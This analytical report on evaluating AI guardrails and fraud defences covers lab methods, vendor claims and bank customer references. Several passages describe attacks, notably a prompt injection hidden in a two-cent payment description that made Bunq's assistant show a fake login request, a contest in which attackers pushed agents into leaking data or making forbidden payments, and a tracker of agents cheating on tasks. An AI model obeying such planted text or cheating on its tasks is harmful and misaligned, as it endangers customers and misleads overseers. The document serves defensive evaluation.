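Rewarding logs is defensible, since a company that knows about an attack can at least limit the damage, but the resulting score is not a true-positive rate. Suppose three guardrails each face 300 attacks. Guardrail A blocks all of them and logs none. Guardrail B blocks and logs 225 and neither blocks nor logs the other 75. Guardrail C blocks and logs 200 and only logs the other 100. All three score 75%, although no attacks get through A, 75 get through B and 100 get through C. SecureIQLab also weights results by risk and by relevance to large companies, so the final figure is even further from a simple share. Its scoring rule for security covers only threats and doesn't specify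 how wrongly blocking a harmless message would change the score.

Automated scripts run predefined attacks, and people also attack the products by hand. The people could adapt their attacks as they learn how each product behaves, which would make this a much stronger test than most. The test's strength depends on how long they keep trying, and the plan sets no minimum time.

Vendors see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them, but SecureIQLab makes the final decision. If a vendor shows that the laboratory set up its product wrongly, the laboratory can retest the product. It applies any change in scoring to every vendor.

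A vendor can ask to opt out on three grounds: its product is outside the test's scope, the product isn't yet generally available, or publication wouldn't serve the public interest. SecureIQLab decides whether the grounds apply. Vendors can ask until the dispute phase ends, even after seeing a bad score. In that case the laboratory lists the product as "Tested, not published", so buyers at least know that a result exists.

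### Who pays, and whether the results appeared

SecureIQLab describes the comparison as non-commissioned and independently funded. It doesn't charge vendors for testing, but it sells them the right to use the results in marketing. A vendor that scores 95% is more likely to buy that right than one that scores 40%, so the laboratory has some reason to want good scores.

SecureIQLab's record suggests that it will publish bad results. In another self-funded test, of cloud firewalls, it found a 62-point gap in scores across 12 vendors. Palo Alto Networks' *SECUREIQLAB REPORT* advertises that the company scored 99.07% in that test, against an average of 64.55%. Buyers learn much more from scores that far apart than from a table in which every vendor gets 98%.

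The laboratory also says it has no known conflicts of interest in choosing vendors for the AI comparison. F5, one of the vendors on the list, had hired the laboratory for a private test of the same kind of product. This doesn't necessarily contradict the statement, which covers only the selection of vendors, but the private test is relevant to buyers reading F5's score.

SecureIQLab had apparently not published the results of its AI security test by early December. It had aimed to publish them before Black Hat, a security conference held each August, and AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in a public register of tests, gives a publication date of 20 July. The laboratory had said its dates might change to allow for vendors' schedules or for fixing newly found flaws, which could explain the delay. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application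 and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) records that the laboratory published a separate test of 12 web firewalls on 3 August.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) keeps the register and checks whether tests follow its standard. The standard requires laboratories to give public notice of a test, treat products equally, and disclose funding and material conflicts of interest. These rules on conduct are useful, but a laboratory could follow all of them and still use easy attacks.

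A test can comply even if its results leave out a product that was tested. In 2025, after the dispute phase of a test had ended, Trend Micro objected to how its product had been chosen and asked to be left out of the report. The laboratory, MRG Effitas, removed it. AMTSO (2025) recorded the removal and still confirmed that the test complied.

### F5's scores

F5 is the only vendor on SecureIQLab's list whose guardrail has detailed public scores from the laboratory. F5 acquired the product, F5 AI Guardrails, with CalypsoAI. The scores come from a private test, separate from the comparison. F5 (2026) reports that the product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%, across ten categories. It blocked 99.33% of prompt injections and 99.01% of attempts to extract sensitive data.

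F5 says it "engaged" SecureIQLab for this test, so F5 commissioned it. F5 also says it had no part in designing or running the test, and calls the results "unbiased". That addresses the concern that the vendor picked the attacks, but a vendor that commissions a private test can usually withhold a poor result. Buyers therefore see the tests that went well and can't tell how many others there were.

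The score of 98.36% looks very precise because the test used 19,679 attacks, which F5 rounds up to "20K+" in one heading. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. But automated testers often produce thousands of attacks by rewording a much smaller number of ideas. If there were only 200 distinct ideas, the margin would be closer to 2 points. Both margins account only for chance in sampling the kinds of attack SecureIQLab used, and a new kind could succeed far more often.

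F5's public summaries of the test don't give a false-positive rate for AI Guardrails or the threshold. F5 publishes a figure of 93.4% for "false positive avoidance" for its web application firewall, an older kind of product that filters ordinary web traffic. Readers could easily mistake this for the guardrail's figure because the two products appear together on the page.

It is also unclear from the summaries whether the attackers adapted to the product. F5 calls the attacks "real-world attack simulations", which could mean either a fixed list of attacks or a person who tries again after each failure. The difference matters a great deal because adaptive attackers beat Google's and Microsoft's guardrails most of the time in academic tests. Unless F5 clarifies this, buyers should probably treat 98.36% as a score against a fixed list. The earlier calculation for an attacker who keeps trying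 also used this score.

F5's guide for customers, *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, advises them to expect vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and their "false-positive tradeoffs". F5 offers the full laboratory report to anyone who fills in a form, and customers who request it should look for those three things first.

SecureIQLab also tested AI Guardrails together with F5's web firewall, and this time the product blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% before. The share that got through rose more than sevenfold, from 0.67% to 5%.

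Chance might explain the gap if the combined test included very few prompt injections. The test had roughly 2,000 attacks and harmless inputs, spread over about 40 test cases that mostly concerned ordinary web attacks. If only 20 of those inputs were prompt injections, a 95% score means one got through, and a guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.67% would let at least one through about an eighth of the time. If there were 100 injections and five got through, a guardrail with that miss rate would do that badly less than one time in a thousand, so the two tests must have used attacks of different difficulty or different settings. F5's summaries don't give the number of injections, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

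In the combined test, SecureIQLab ran the attacks on AI applications against the web firewall alone, which blocked 19%, and then with AI Guardrails added, which raised the figure to 97%. This comparison isolates the guardrail's contribution, so it is decent evidence that the product stops many attacks that a conventional firewall misses. It doesn't show how F5's guardrail compares with a competitor's.

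### NSS Labs

In April 2026, NSS Labs (2026) published a more ambitious method for testing what it calls AI protection systems. Its eight parts cover prompt injection, data leaks, resilience, the accuracy of policy enforcement, agents and their tools, record-keeping, speed, and use with different models. NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations and to test agents, which SecureIQLab mostly leaves out.

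Vendors don't get full details of the test cases in advance, which stops them from tuning a product to the test as they could with a public benchmark. But the test cases are fixed, and a product that does well on them may fail against an adaptive attacker who spends an afternoon studying it.

NSS Labs will test each product on the features its vendor documents publicly, and it doesn't intend to name a single winner. This approach is fair to small companies that do one job well, but it makes the scores hard to compare. If one vendor advertises only a prompt filter and another advertises protection for prompts, agents and stored documents, the second vendor's product will get a longer and probably harder test. If the narrow product scored 97% and the broad one 91%, a buyer couldn't conclude that the narrow one filters prompts better.

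Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is the lead partner and helps develop and run the program, according to NSS Labs (2026). Vendors have also had some influence. F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, contributed to an NSS Labs white paper on testing guardrails, which Business Wire carried. The laboratory invited vendors and their customers to comment on its draft until 15 May. Consulting vendors makes sense because they know where the hard cases are, but they also have an interest in a test that their own products can pass.

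NSS Labs doesn't appear to have published any results for AI protection systems, but its test of a cloud security service gives some idea of what to expect. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) reports an overall score of 98.85% and says the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 harmless samples. If NSS Labs also reports wrongly blocked samples for guardrails, buyers will get the false-positive rate that F5's summaries lack.

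According to the announcement, the service had an "exploit block rate" of 99.05% but blocked 311 of 317 exploits, which is 98.1%. The laboratory presumably gave more weight to severe exploits. That may be sensible, but it means a published block rate isn't necessarily the share of attacks blocked, so the raw counts are worth checking.

### The dispute with CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects computers, hired the testing laboratory NSS Labs for private tests in 2016, then ended the arrangement because it had concerns about the quality of the tests. NSS Labs obtained the software through a reseller and tested it anyway. CrowdStrike asked a court to stop publication, but the court refused, and NSS Labs published a report in February 2017 in which it gave the product a poor grade.

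Two years later NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised as part of a confidential settlement, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS Labs said its testing had been incomplete and that it hadn't switched on the product's prevention features properly. Outsiders can't know how much the lawsuits influenced that statement, but the error it describes is specific and plausible. The same error could easily happen with a guardrail, because its results depend on the threshold and on which content the customer sends it. This is a good reason to let vendors check the configuration before a test, as SecureIQLab does.

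Giving vendors a larger role also has a drawback. In 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike and two other vendors, accusing them of conspiring to prevent it from testing their products. It objected to restrictive software licences and to a draft AMTSO standard that required laboratories to tell vendors in advance how their products would be tested. NSS Labs compared this requirement to handing out the answers. A judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend them, and the company dropped the suit instead, according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

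That year the laboratory also began hiding the names of vendors with low scores, a policy its chief executive at the time called "promote, not demote". This probably led to fewer lawsuits, but it removed much of what buyers wanted to know. When good products publish their scores, a buyer who knows that a vendor took the test can reasonably be suspicious if it has no published score. If the laboratory hides the names, buyers cannot tell whether a vendor failed or never took part.

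NSS Labs closed in 2020. According to the company's announcement of its return, its current chief executive, Vikram Phatak, bought some of its assets and rebuilt it, so its current practices may differ from those of 2019. It now sells testing services and is the official testing partner of CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that publishes results.

Public tests can help even customers who never read them. NSS Labs recently found ways past Palo Alto Networks' and Fortinet's network firewalls, and both companies then issued updates, according to the laboratory's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*. AI guardrails may benefit less from such tests, because a flaw in how a firewall handles network packets often has an exact fix, whereas a vendor that blocks one wording of a malicious instruction still has to guard against all the others.

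### China's standard for AI firewalls

In September 2026 a laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute announced the first results under a new standard, T/CCIA 006-2026, whose title translates as "Security technical requirements for artificial intelligence firewalls". The prefix marks it as the standard of an industry association, the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, which also helped run the competition in Jinan where the laboratory announced the results.

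The product that passed was Huawei's HiSecEngine USG6855G, according to *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 东方网 (Eastday). The article describes a network firewall with a built-in AI engine that looks for unknown malicious traffic, AI-generated attacks and hidden intrusions. This firewall uses AI to protect a network, whereas Lakera and F5 use similar names for products that protect an AI model from attacks by users or in documents. A network firewall could pass this test without having to recognise a prompt injection in an email.

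A buyer outside China could easily misread the certificate. Even a buyer who wants this type of firewall learns only that Huawei's firewall met the requirements. The article doesn't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate or describe the attacks, and much of it reads like Huawei's own publicity.

### What analysts rank

Analyst firms also rank vendors, and vendors advertise the rankings alongside laboratory scores. In June 2026 Gartner named Palo Alto Networks the "Company to Beat" in AI security platforms for the second year running. Palo Alto Networks (2026) quotes Gartner's reasons, including that its purchases of Portkey, Koi Security, Chronosphere and CyberArk had broadened what the platform covers. This is a judgement about market position, which may interest a company that wants a single supplier but doesn't show how hard the platform's detectors are to fool.

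CNews' Russian ranking, *Защита ИИ в корпоративной среде (AI Firewall/AI Secure Gateway) 2026* (2026), is more open about its criteria. It compared AI firewalls on protective features, logging, performance, and development and support. Its criteria included how fast a vendor's support staff respond to critical incidents and whether the vendor had results from tests under heavy load. Orion Soft's StarGuard AI came first with 675 points, ahead of Infera AI.Firewall with 630. Readers can't tell from the totals whether the 45-point lead reflects better detection or faster support.

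Features are easy to count, and a missing one can rule out a product without a test. For example, a company that needs to inspect tool calls can reject a guardrail that can't do it. When several products have the feature, the buyer still has to find out how well each one works.

### When vendors test other companies' AI

Security vendors publish many tests of their own, but most measure AI models or agents rather than guardrails. A model test measures how often an attacker can make the model misbehave, while a guardrail test measures how many of those attacks the guardrail stops and how much harmless work it blocks.

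In 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute to test models acting as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded, for instance by getting an agent to reveal private data or make a forbidden payment. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

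The contest is strong evidence that agents were vulnerable, because participants competed for prizes and could change their approach after each failure, and the institute, a government body, did not sell guardrails. It is also strong evidence that Gray Swan is skilled at organising attacks, but it didn't evaluate Cygnal, the company's guardrail.

Gray Swan turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, which AI developers cite in their system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The reported figures are lower, presumably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

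Guardrail vendors could report their results in the same form. Customers would learn much more about persistent attackers from a figure for a hundred attempts than from F5's 98.36%. Anthropic's figures are for a model that newer models have since replaced. They also came from particularly strong attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary attackers succeed.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on their assigned tasks without any outside attacker. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are useful to a company choosing a model, but an agent that never cheats may still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, and the tracker doesn't show whether Cygnal would catch either problem. OpenAI, whose model had the lowest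 rate, is a Gray Swan customer and has a Gray Swan founder on its board. Nothing suggests that this affected the ranking, but it is a reason for outsiders to rerun the scenarios.

Other vendors do much the same. F5 publishes leaderboards that draw on CalypsoAI's attack library. F5 adds more than 10,000 prompts to the library each month, according to a press release on CIO Influence. The leaderboards rank AI models but not F5's own guardrail. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) rates more than 100 AI agents. Adversa, which sells AI security testing, calls the rating independent and has made its scoring framework open source, so others can examine how it weighs different risks. A low rating might persuade an agent's owner to buy protection, but it doesn't help the owner choose a product.

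Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, compared the guardrails built into three cloud platforms, counting both missed attacks and false alarms. The filters on incoming prompts often flagged harmless requests to review computer code, and they missed some injections that used role-play or indirect requests. Palo Alto Networks competes with the cloud companies, but anyone can check whether a flagged code review request was harmless. The comparison left out Palo Alto's own product, Prisma AIRS, which makes it less useful to the company's customers.

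Gray Swan is well placed to run a better test because it has the attacks, thousands of willing attackers and a guardrail that works separately from the model. It could run the same contest with Cygnal switched on for only half the agents, let the participants adapt to both groups, and publish the attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts. It would also have to report how many harmless tasks Cygnal blocked, and somebody other than Gray Swan should choose those tasks.

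## Customers in finance and payments

A payment firm can turn on a new fraud control for half of its customers and learn from disputed payments within months whether it stopped any fraud. Few other buyers get such clear feedback, so finance is a promising place to look for evidence that protection against attacks works. AI security vendors often name banks as customers, but a listed bank may use the product every day, may have tried it once, or may only own shares in the vendor.

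### Robust Intelligence's named customers

In a May 2024 announcement about industry awards, Robust Intelligence (2024) named JPMorgan Chase, the payroll company ADP and three other organisations as users of its product, but didn't say what any of them used it for. Warner also counts JPMorgan Chase as a customer, but that account comes from the startup's first investor. The bank doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the product.

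A bank's silence about its security suppliers proves little, since banks have good reason not to tell attackers what protects them. But JPMorgan Chase does praise some suppliers. *Reality Defender Inducted Into JPMorganChase's 2025 Hall of Innovation* quotes someone at J.P. Morgan who credits Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, with helping to protect the bank's communications from impersonation. Even without measurements, a statement from the buyer deserves more weight than a name on a vendor's customer list.

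The evidence for PayPal is weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) reported that PayPal used the software, and Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m* named PayPal alongside Expedia and the insurer Tokio Marine. The articles covered the same funding round, so both probably got the name from the company. Welcome to the Jungle's *Robust Intelligence*, a profile on a jobs site, describes PayPal as "signed up", which could mean anything from a free trial to a company-wide contract. PayPal isn't on the May 2024 list. It may have stopped being a customer by then, or the list may have included only some customers.

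*Driving Away Fraudsters at Paypal* (2018), an older case study from another vendor, the machine-learning company H2O.ai, does give a figure. It advertises a 6% increase in model accuracy, which is hard to interpret. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate, so the 6% must refer to some other measure or to a sample with far more fraud.

Robust Intelligence published fuller stories about four customers: Expedia, the security company CrowdStrike, the technology company NEC and the insurer Sompo Japan. According to Robust Intelligence, the product saved CrowdStrike the work of more than one full-time employee, and Expedia the work of more than two data scientists a year. These savings on testing don't show how many attacks the product stopped. At Sompo Japan, a risk assessment of an AI application found several vulnerabilities that the developers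 hadn't expected. Like the pilot at the Fortune 100 company, the assessment provides more evidence about the testing than about the firewall.

The most relevant customer for card fraud is Intelligent Wave, a Japanese company that sells fraud scoring to card issuers. It ran Robust Intelligence's stress tests on its scoring model, used the results to build a better one, and tuned that model for each client. Robust Intelligence reports that accuracy improved "drastically" but gives no figures. A senior manager at Intelligent Wave confirms that the software helped, so the deployment was real and the customer was satisfied. Since the early stress tests looked mainly for bad data, the improvement may have little to do with resisting attackers.

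Robust Intelligence's documentation includes the *RI Fraud Classification Walkthrough*, in which the reader plays a data scientist at a payment processor that has just bought the platform. The reader sends 30 days of stored payments and predictions to the firewall, which checks for bad data and gradual changes in the traffic. A firm that used the firewall this way would learn that its model was getting worse only after fraudulent payments had gone through.

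### Resistant AI's payment clients

Resistant AI sells to many more payment firms. Tech.eu's *Resistant AI raises $25M Series B to fortify fintechs and AI agents* (2025) lists Payoneer, Finom, Close Brothers and Bank of Valletta as customers and describes the company's models as making financial firms' AI "resilient to manipulation and attack". The Payments Association's *Resistant AI*, a directory entry that the company seems to have written, adds Verto and Holvi.

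Payoneer, which handles international payments for small businesses, uses the product to check new customers' proof of address, proof of income or company certificates. The software looks for signs of forgery without reading the text. It also compares documents from different applicants, because forgers often make hundreds of fakes from one template. Resistant AI's *Fast, fraud-free document processing for Payoneer accounts* quotes two named Payoneer employees, one of whom calls it "probably the best tool we have in our review flow".

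The case study also cites "99.2% verdict accuracy" without giving the share of documents that were forged. If 10 documents in 1,000 are forgeries, software that misses eight of them and raises no false alarms gets 992 verdicts right, which is 99.2%. Payoneer's results are presumably much better, since its staff like the product, but the published figure is consistent with missing most forgeries.

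Payoneer's endorsement also doesn't cover payment fraud. In December 2025 it chose another company, Oscilar, to modernise fraud prevention in its core payment systems, according to TechIntelPro's *Payoneer Partners with Oscilar for AI Fraud Prevention* (2025).

Finom, which provides accounts and invoicing to small businesses, has used Resistant AI since mid-2022 to look for money laundering. Before that, 95% of the alerts from Finom's own rules were false. Resistant AI's *Cross-border AML transaction monitoring with Finom* reports that the number of detectors grew from 16 to 28 in two months, and quotes Finom's head of risk on an early success in the Netherlands. It doesn't give the share of false alerts after Finom began using Resistant AI.

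Another Finom supplier, Taktile, sells software for managing such rules and credits it with cutting Finom's false positives by 75% and alerts by 60%. Both vendors may well have helped, but unless Finom tested the products separately, nobody can say how much of the improvement each one caused.

### Banks with AI assistants

NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells guardrails and other controls for AI agents, raised $20 million in June 2026. NeuralTrust (2026) names two Spanish banks, Abanca and Banc Sabadell, as customers. Sabadell also invested in the June round, so it gains if other banks buy the product. *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company pitches itself to European banks and governments as an alternative to American suppliers. Wanting a European supplier may be a sensible reason to buy, but it is unrelated to how robust the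 product is.

NeuralTrust says that about 1.2% of the agent interactions it inspects are malicious and that it catches and stops them. The figure can only count interactions the product flagged, so it leaves out missed attacks and may include false alarms. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag almost as much traffic even if there were no attacks.

The most detailed case study of a named bank is about Abanca's chat assistant, SofIA, which serves more than two million customers. Abanca tests each new version with software from Galtea before release. According to Galtea's *How ABANCA delivered a safer AI assistant to 2 million customers*, SofIA's security score was 59% at first, 95% after one round of fixes and eventually 100%. Abanca's head of AI says the tests uncovered vulnerabilities the bank would probably have missed. This claim is believable because the bank could easily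 confirm it.

The score of 100% is weaker evidence because Galtea's software wrote the attacks, its language models judged the replies, and the bank fixed what failed. The score therefore means that SofIA passed the tests it was given. Galtea also reports finding 23.6 times as many vulnerabilities per round as the bank's earlier manual checks, but those checks covered only answer quality, not attacks.

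According to Galtea's case study, the cost of a full round of testing also fell from €51,726 to €15,000, which the bank's accounts could confirm. The claimed €280,000 a year in avoided regulatory risk, however, is calculated by multiplying an assumed 1% chance of an incident by an assumed €35 million loss and an assumed 80% reduction. Galtea also reports no incidents since SofIA's launch, but Abanca is a NeuralTrust customer too, and the clean record could be due to either product or to a lack of capable attackers.

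F5 has published case studies of two large banks without naming them. The first bank, whose failure could endanger the global financial system, had more than 50 uses of AI ready to launch, but its internal auditors couldn't confirm that they were safe. After a competitive trial of several vendors, the bank chose to deploy F5's guardrail. F5 reports accuracy of more than 98% and protection rates above 90% against prompt injection, jailbreaks and other threats. The protection rates come from a red-teaming product that F5 also sells. The case study describes how the system will behave "once live", which suggests that the bank hadn't yet put it into use.

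The second bank's live applications handle about 100,000 prompts a day. According to F5, it tested the guardrail in several phases and first ran it in audit mode, which normally means that the software records problems without blocking anything. It judged the guardrail by its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks flagged, $FP$ the number of harmless texts flagged and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. F5 says the bank's requirement was met but doesn't publish the score. A bare score would be hard to interpret anyway. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts scores 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of each. On 100,000 prompts that include 100 attacks, the same detector scores 0.15.

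Other customer references are even weaker. Lasso's *GenAI in Financial Services* (2025) quotes praise from the security chief of an unnamed "Large European Bank", so outsiders cannot check it. Galtea's *Set a measurable standard for high-stakes banking AI systems* includes the logos of Sabadell and the insurer Zurich without explaining what either company uses.

### Investors that look like customers

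Hudson River Trading, a trading firm, took part in Gray Swan's May 2026 funding round. Link lists the firm as an investor and names no bank or trading firm as a customer. The investment doesn't show whether Hudson River Trading uses Gray Swan's products.

Citigroup's venture arm also invested in Lakera. Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues explain the decision in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*, where they give a true-positive rate of over 97.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.16%, "according to user testing". This is more informative than Lakera's advertised range because it includes both rates. But the investors don't identify the users or the attacks, and they don't say that Citigroup tested or bought the product.

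| Institution | Vendor | Relationship | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, ADP | Robust Intelligence | Customers, use undisclosed | None |
| PayPal | Robust Intelligence | Customer in 2021, use undisclosed | None |
| Intelligent Wave | Robust Intelligence | Deployment on a card-fraud model | Better accuracy, no figures |
| Payoneer | Resistant AI | Deployment for documents | 99.2% "verdict accuracy" |
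| Finom | Resistant AI | Deployment for money laundering | 12 new detectors |
| Banc Sabadell | NeuralTrust | Customer and investor | None |
| Abanca | NeuralTrust | Customer | None |
| Abanca | Galtea | Tests before each release | Security score from 59% to 100% |
| Unnamed systemically important bank | F5 | Competitive trial, then selection | Over 98% accuracy |
| Unnamed investment bank | F5 | Trial, then deployment | None |
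| Citi Ventures | Lakera | Investment | Repeats users' figures |
| Hudson River Trading | Gray Swan | Investment | None |

### Attacks on fraud models

Attackers have a lot to gain from evading fraud models. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) cites an estimate that card fraud cost £574.2 million in the United Kingdom in 2020. Researchers were nevertheless slow to study these attacks. A survey, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), argued that fraud-detection systems needed secure learning methods, but *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) still found only a handful of studies of adversarial attacks on card-fraud detection, as most adversarial attacks had been designed for images.

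*Foe for Fraud* used real card transactions and found that fraud models were vulnerable to black-box attacks and to transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the thief practises on a separate model and so needs few attempts on the bank itself.

*FRAUD-RLA* uses reinforcement learning to attack fraud models. Its software proposes a payment, receives a reward if the fraud model accepts it, and gradually shifts towards the kinds of payment that succeed. In tests on real and synthetic data, this was the most effective of the attacks compared. The paper also includes a threat model written for card fraud, because attacks borrowed from image recognition tend to ignore what a thief can and can't change.

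These experiments make it plausible that a capable thief could defeat an undefended fraud model. They don't show how often thieves do so, or whether any commercial product would stop them. Real attempts also cost money. If a bank cancels a stolen card after three suspicious payments, a thief who needs 3,000 attempts to learn how to evade the model uses up about 1,000 cards.

### Testing a fraud defence against later disputes

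A payment firm can observe real thieves, which a laboratory can't. When cardholders notice a payment they didn't make, they dispute it, and the bank can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. Disputes can arrive months later, but the firm learns from them which payments it approved by mistake. Vendors of fraud tools can therefore report results in money lost or saved. PayPal, for example, says that fraudulent card transactions at the ticket seller Tickeri fell by 53% and chargeback disputes by 27.5% after Tickeri adopted PayPal's payment and fraud tools. There was no comparison group, so some of that fall could have had other causes.

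A payment firm could run a stronger test of a new defence as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. The firm decides what it will count, namely fraud that gets through and harmless payments that it declines. It also decides to wait 120 days for disputes.
2. It runs old payments through the defence. This quickly reveals false alarms, but the thieves in the old data were trying to beat the old system, so it can't show how they will respond to the new one.
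3. It assigns cards at random to two groups that each make 5 million payments a month. Group A keeps the existing fraud model, and group B gets the same model plus the defence. Assigning whole cards prevents a thief from retrying the same card until a payment lands in the weaker group.
4. In group B, the defence flags 10,000 payments that the existing model would have approved. The firm blocks 9,500 of them and lets a random 500 through, because nobody disputes a payment that never happened.
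5. After 120 days, cardholders have reported 2,000 frauds in group A and 1,525 in group B. If the frauds were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 120. Of the 500 flagged payments that went through, 25 were fraudulent, or 5%. This suggests that the 9,500 blocked payments included about 475 frauds, which matches the gap between the groups, and about 9,025 harmless payments.
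6. The firm compares the costs. At $200 per fraud, the defence saved $95,000 that month. If each wrongly declined payment costs $5 in lost fees and annoyed customers, the false alarms cost about $45,000.
7. It keeps both groups running. If group A still has about 2,000 frauds a month after half a year but group B has risen to 1,900, thieves have probably learned to get around the defence.

Payments customers can do much of the testing of fraud filters themselves. PayPal's *Improve risk decisions with our robust data set* describes a split test and a simulation on past transactions that merchants can use when they change their filters. The split test is especially valuable because criminals adapt their attacks to the live filter, so the firm doesn't have to hire anyone to design an adaptive attack.

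The test has some weaknesses. Thieves often work in gangs, so a few dozen people may have committed all 2,000 frauds, which would make the margin of error larger than the simple calculation gives. Some cardholders dispute purchases they made, although random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups. Thieves who fail in group B may move to cards in group A, which would exaggerate the benefit. The firm can check for this by comparing total fraud across both groups with earlier months.

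Robust Intelligence's case study of Intelligent Wave doesn't report a comparison with a control group, although card issuers would have had the disputes needed for one. Publishing such a comparison from even one issuer would have been better evidence than all of the company's named customers.

### Why guardrails leave no such record

A missed prompt injection doesn't usually lead to a chargeback. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how the security firm Blue41 demonstrated a prompt injection attack on the chat assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put an instruction for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed a fake request to log in again, which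 appeared to come from the bank.

According to Blue41, the assistant's guardrails didn't stop the instruction because it looked too much like ordinary transaction data. Blue41 sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, so it has an interest in showing that guardrails aren't enough. But the attack did work, and the bank then fixed the flaw.

If a criminal had done this, the customer might have typed a password into the fake page and lost money a week later. The customer would have reported the loss, but the bank would probably have recorded it as ordinary phishing. Nothing in the complaint would have pointed to a two-cent payment or to the guardrail that missed it. If the assistant had leaked account details instead, the customer might not have complained. A guardrail's logs don't reveal such attacks, because they record a missed attack as harmless text.

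Firms get slightly better feedback from agents that make payments. If a hidden instruction makes an agent pay the wrong account, the customer will probably dispute the payment, and a firm that has stored all the text the agent read can look for the cause. But there may be too few of these payments to compare products. If one group of agents made ten and another made five, chance could easily explain the difference.

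A Wolters Kluwer study found that most banks were unprepared to stop or report a failing AI model, according to *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026).

### What a bank's purchase implies

When vendors name banks as customers, they invite other buyers to reason that banks are careful, so a product good enough for a bank must be good. Spelled out, the argument needs several premises:

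1. The bank uses the product, and hasn't just tried it or invested in the vendor.
2. Before buying, the bank tested how well the product resists attacks.
3. The test could distinguish a robust product from a weak one.
4. The bank would have rejected a product that did badly.
5. The product hasn't changed much since, and other buyers will use it in a similar way.

Based on public information, Hudson River Trading and Citi Ventures don't satisfy the first premise. The fifth is a problem for Robust Intelligence because its firewall first checked payment records and later checked prompts, so an endorsement of the earlier product is weak evidence about the later one.

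The middle premises determine how strongly a purchase indicates that a product is robust. Suppose that 30 of 100 products are robust, and a bank buys 60% of the robust products and 40% of the others. It then buys 18 robust products and 28 others, so 39% of its purchases are robust. Learning that the bank bought a product therefore raises the chance that it is robust only from 30% to 39%.

If careful testing cuts the share of non-robust products that the bank buys from 40% to 10%, the bank buys 18 robust products and seven others, so the chance that a product it buys is robust rises to 72%. As with academic founders, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the rates for robust and non-robust products differ, not on the bank's size or reputation.

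Banks may test products better than most buyers do. They employ people to check their models independently, partly because regulators expect it, and both of F5's banks ran trials before choosing. But banks also find it hard to measure resistance to new attacks, and other qualities can decide a purchase. F5 calls its quick response to one bank's request a "critical selection factor".

Outsiders also rarely see the results of a bank's tests, so they can't tell whether the second figure is closer to 40% or to 10%. Nor do they learn which products the bank rejected, which would be useful because a rejected product is less likely to be robust. In the example with careful testing, the bank rejects 12 robust products and 63 others, so a rejected product has only a 16% chance of being robust. F5 doesn't name the vendors that lost to it. Even published names can be removed, as Bunq's was from a later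 version of Blue41's case study.

Some banks buy a guardrail mainly to satisfy auditors. F5's first bank needed evidence for its auditors before it could launch anything, and even a weak product can produce evidence such as logs and reports. Suppose half of all banks test carefully and the other half buy 60% of products regardless of quality. An outsider who doesn't know which kind of bank bought a product should put the chance that the product is robust at 42%, compared with 72% if the bank is known to test carefully.

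A long customer list is weaker evidence if banks copy each other's purchases. If five banks decided independently, with the 60% and 40% from the first example, their purchases together would raise the chance to about 76%. If four of them copied the first, it would stay at 39%. Vendors encourage copying by putting banks' logos on their web pages.

A bundled purchase may provide no information. Citizens Financial, an American bank, told Fortune (2024) that it had built its AI work on its existing relationships with Microsoft and Amazon because much of the infrastructure was already in place. If a guardrail comes with such a contract, the chance stays at 30%.

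A bank could make its endorsement much more useful, without helping attackers, by stating how many products it compared, how long skilled people attacked each one, and whether it paid separately for the one it chose.

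## What regulators require as proof that a tool works

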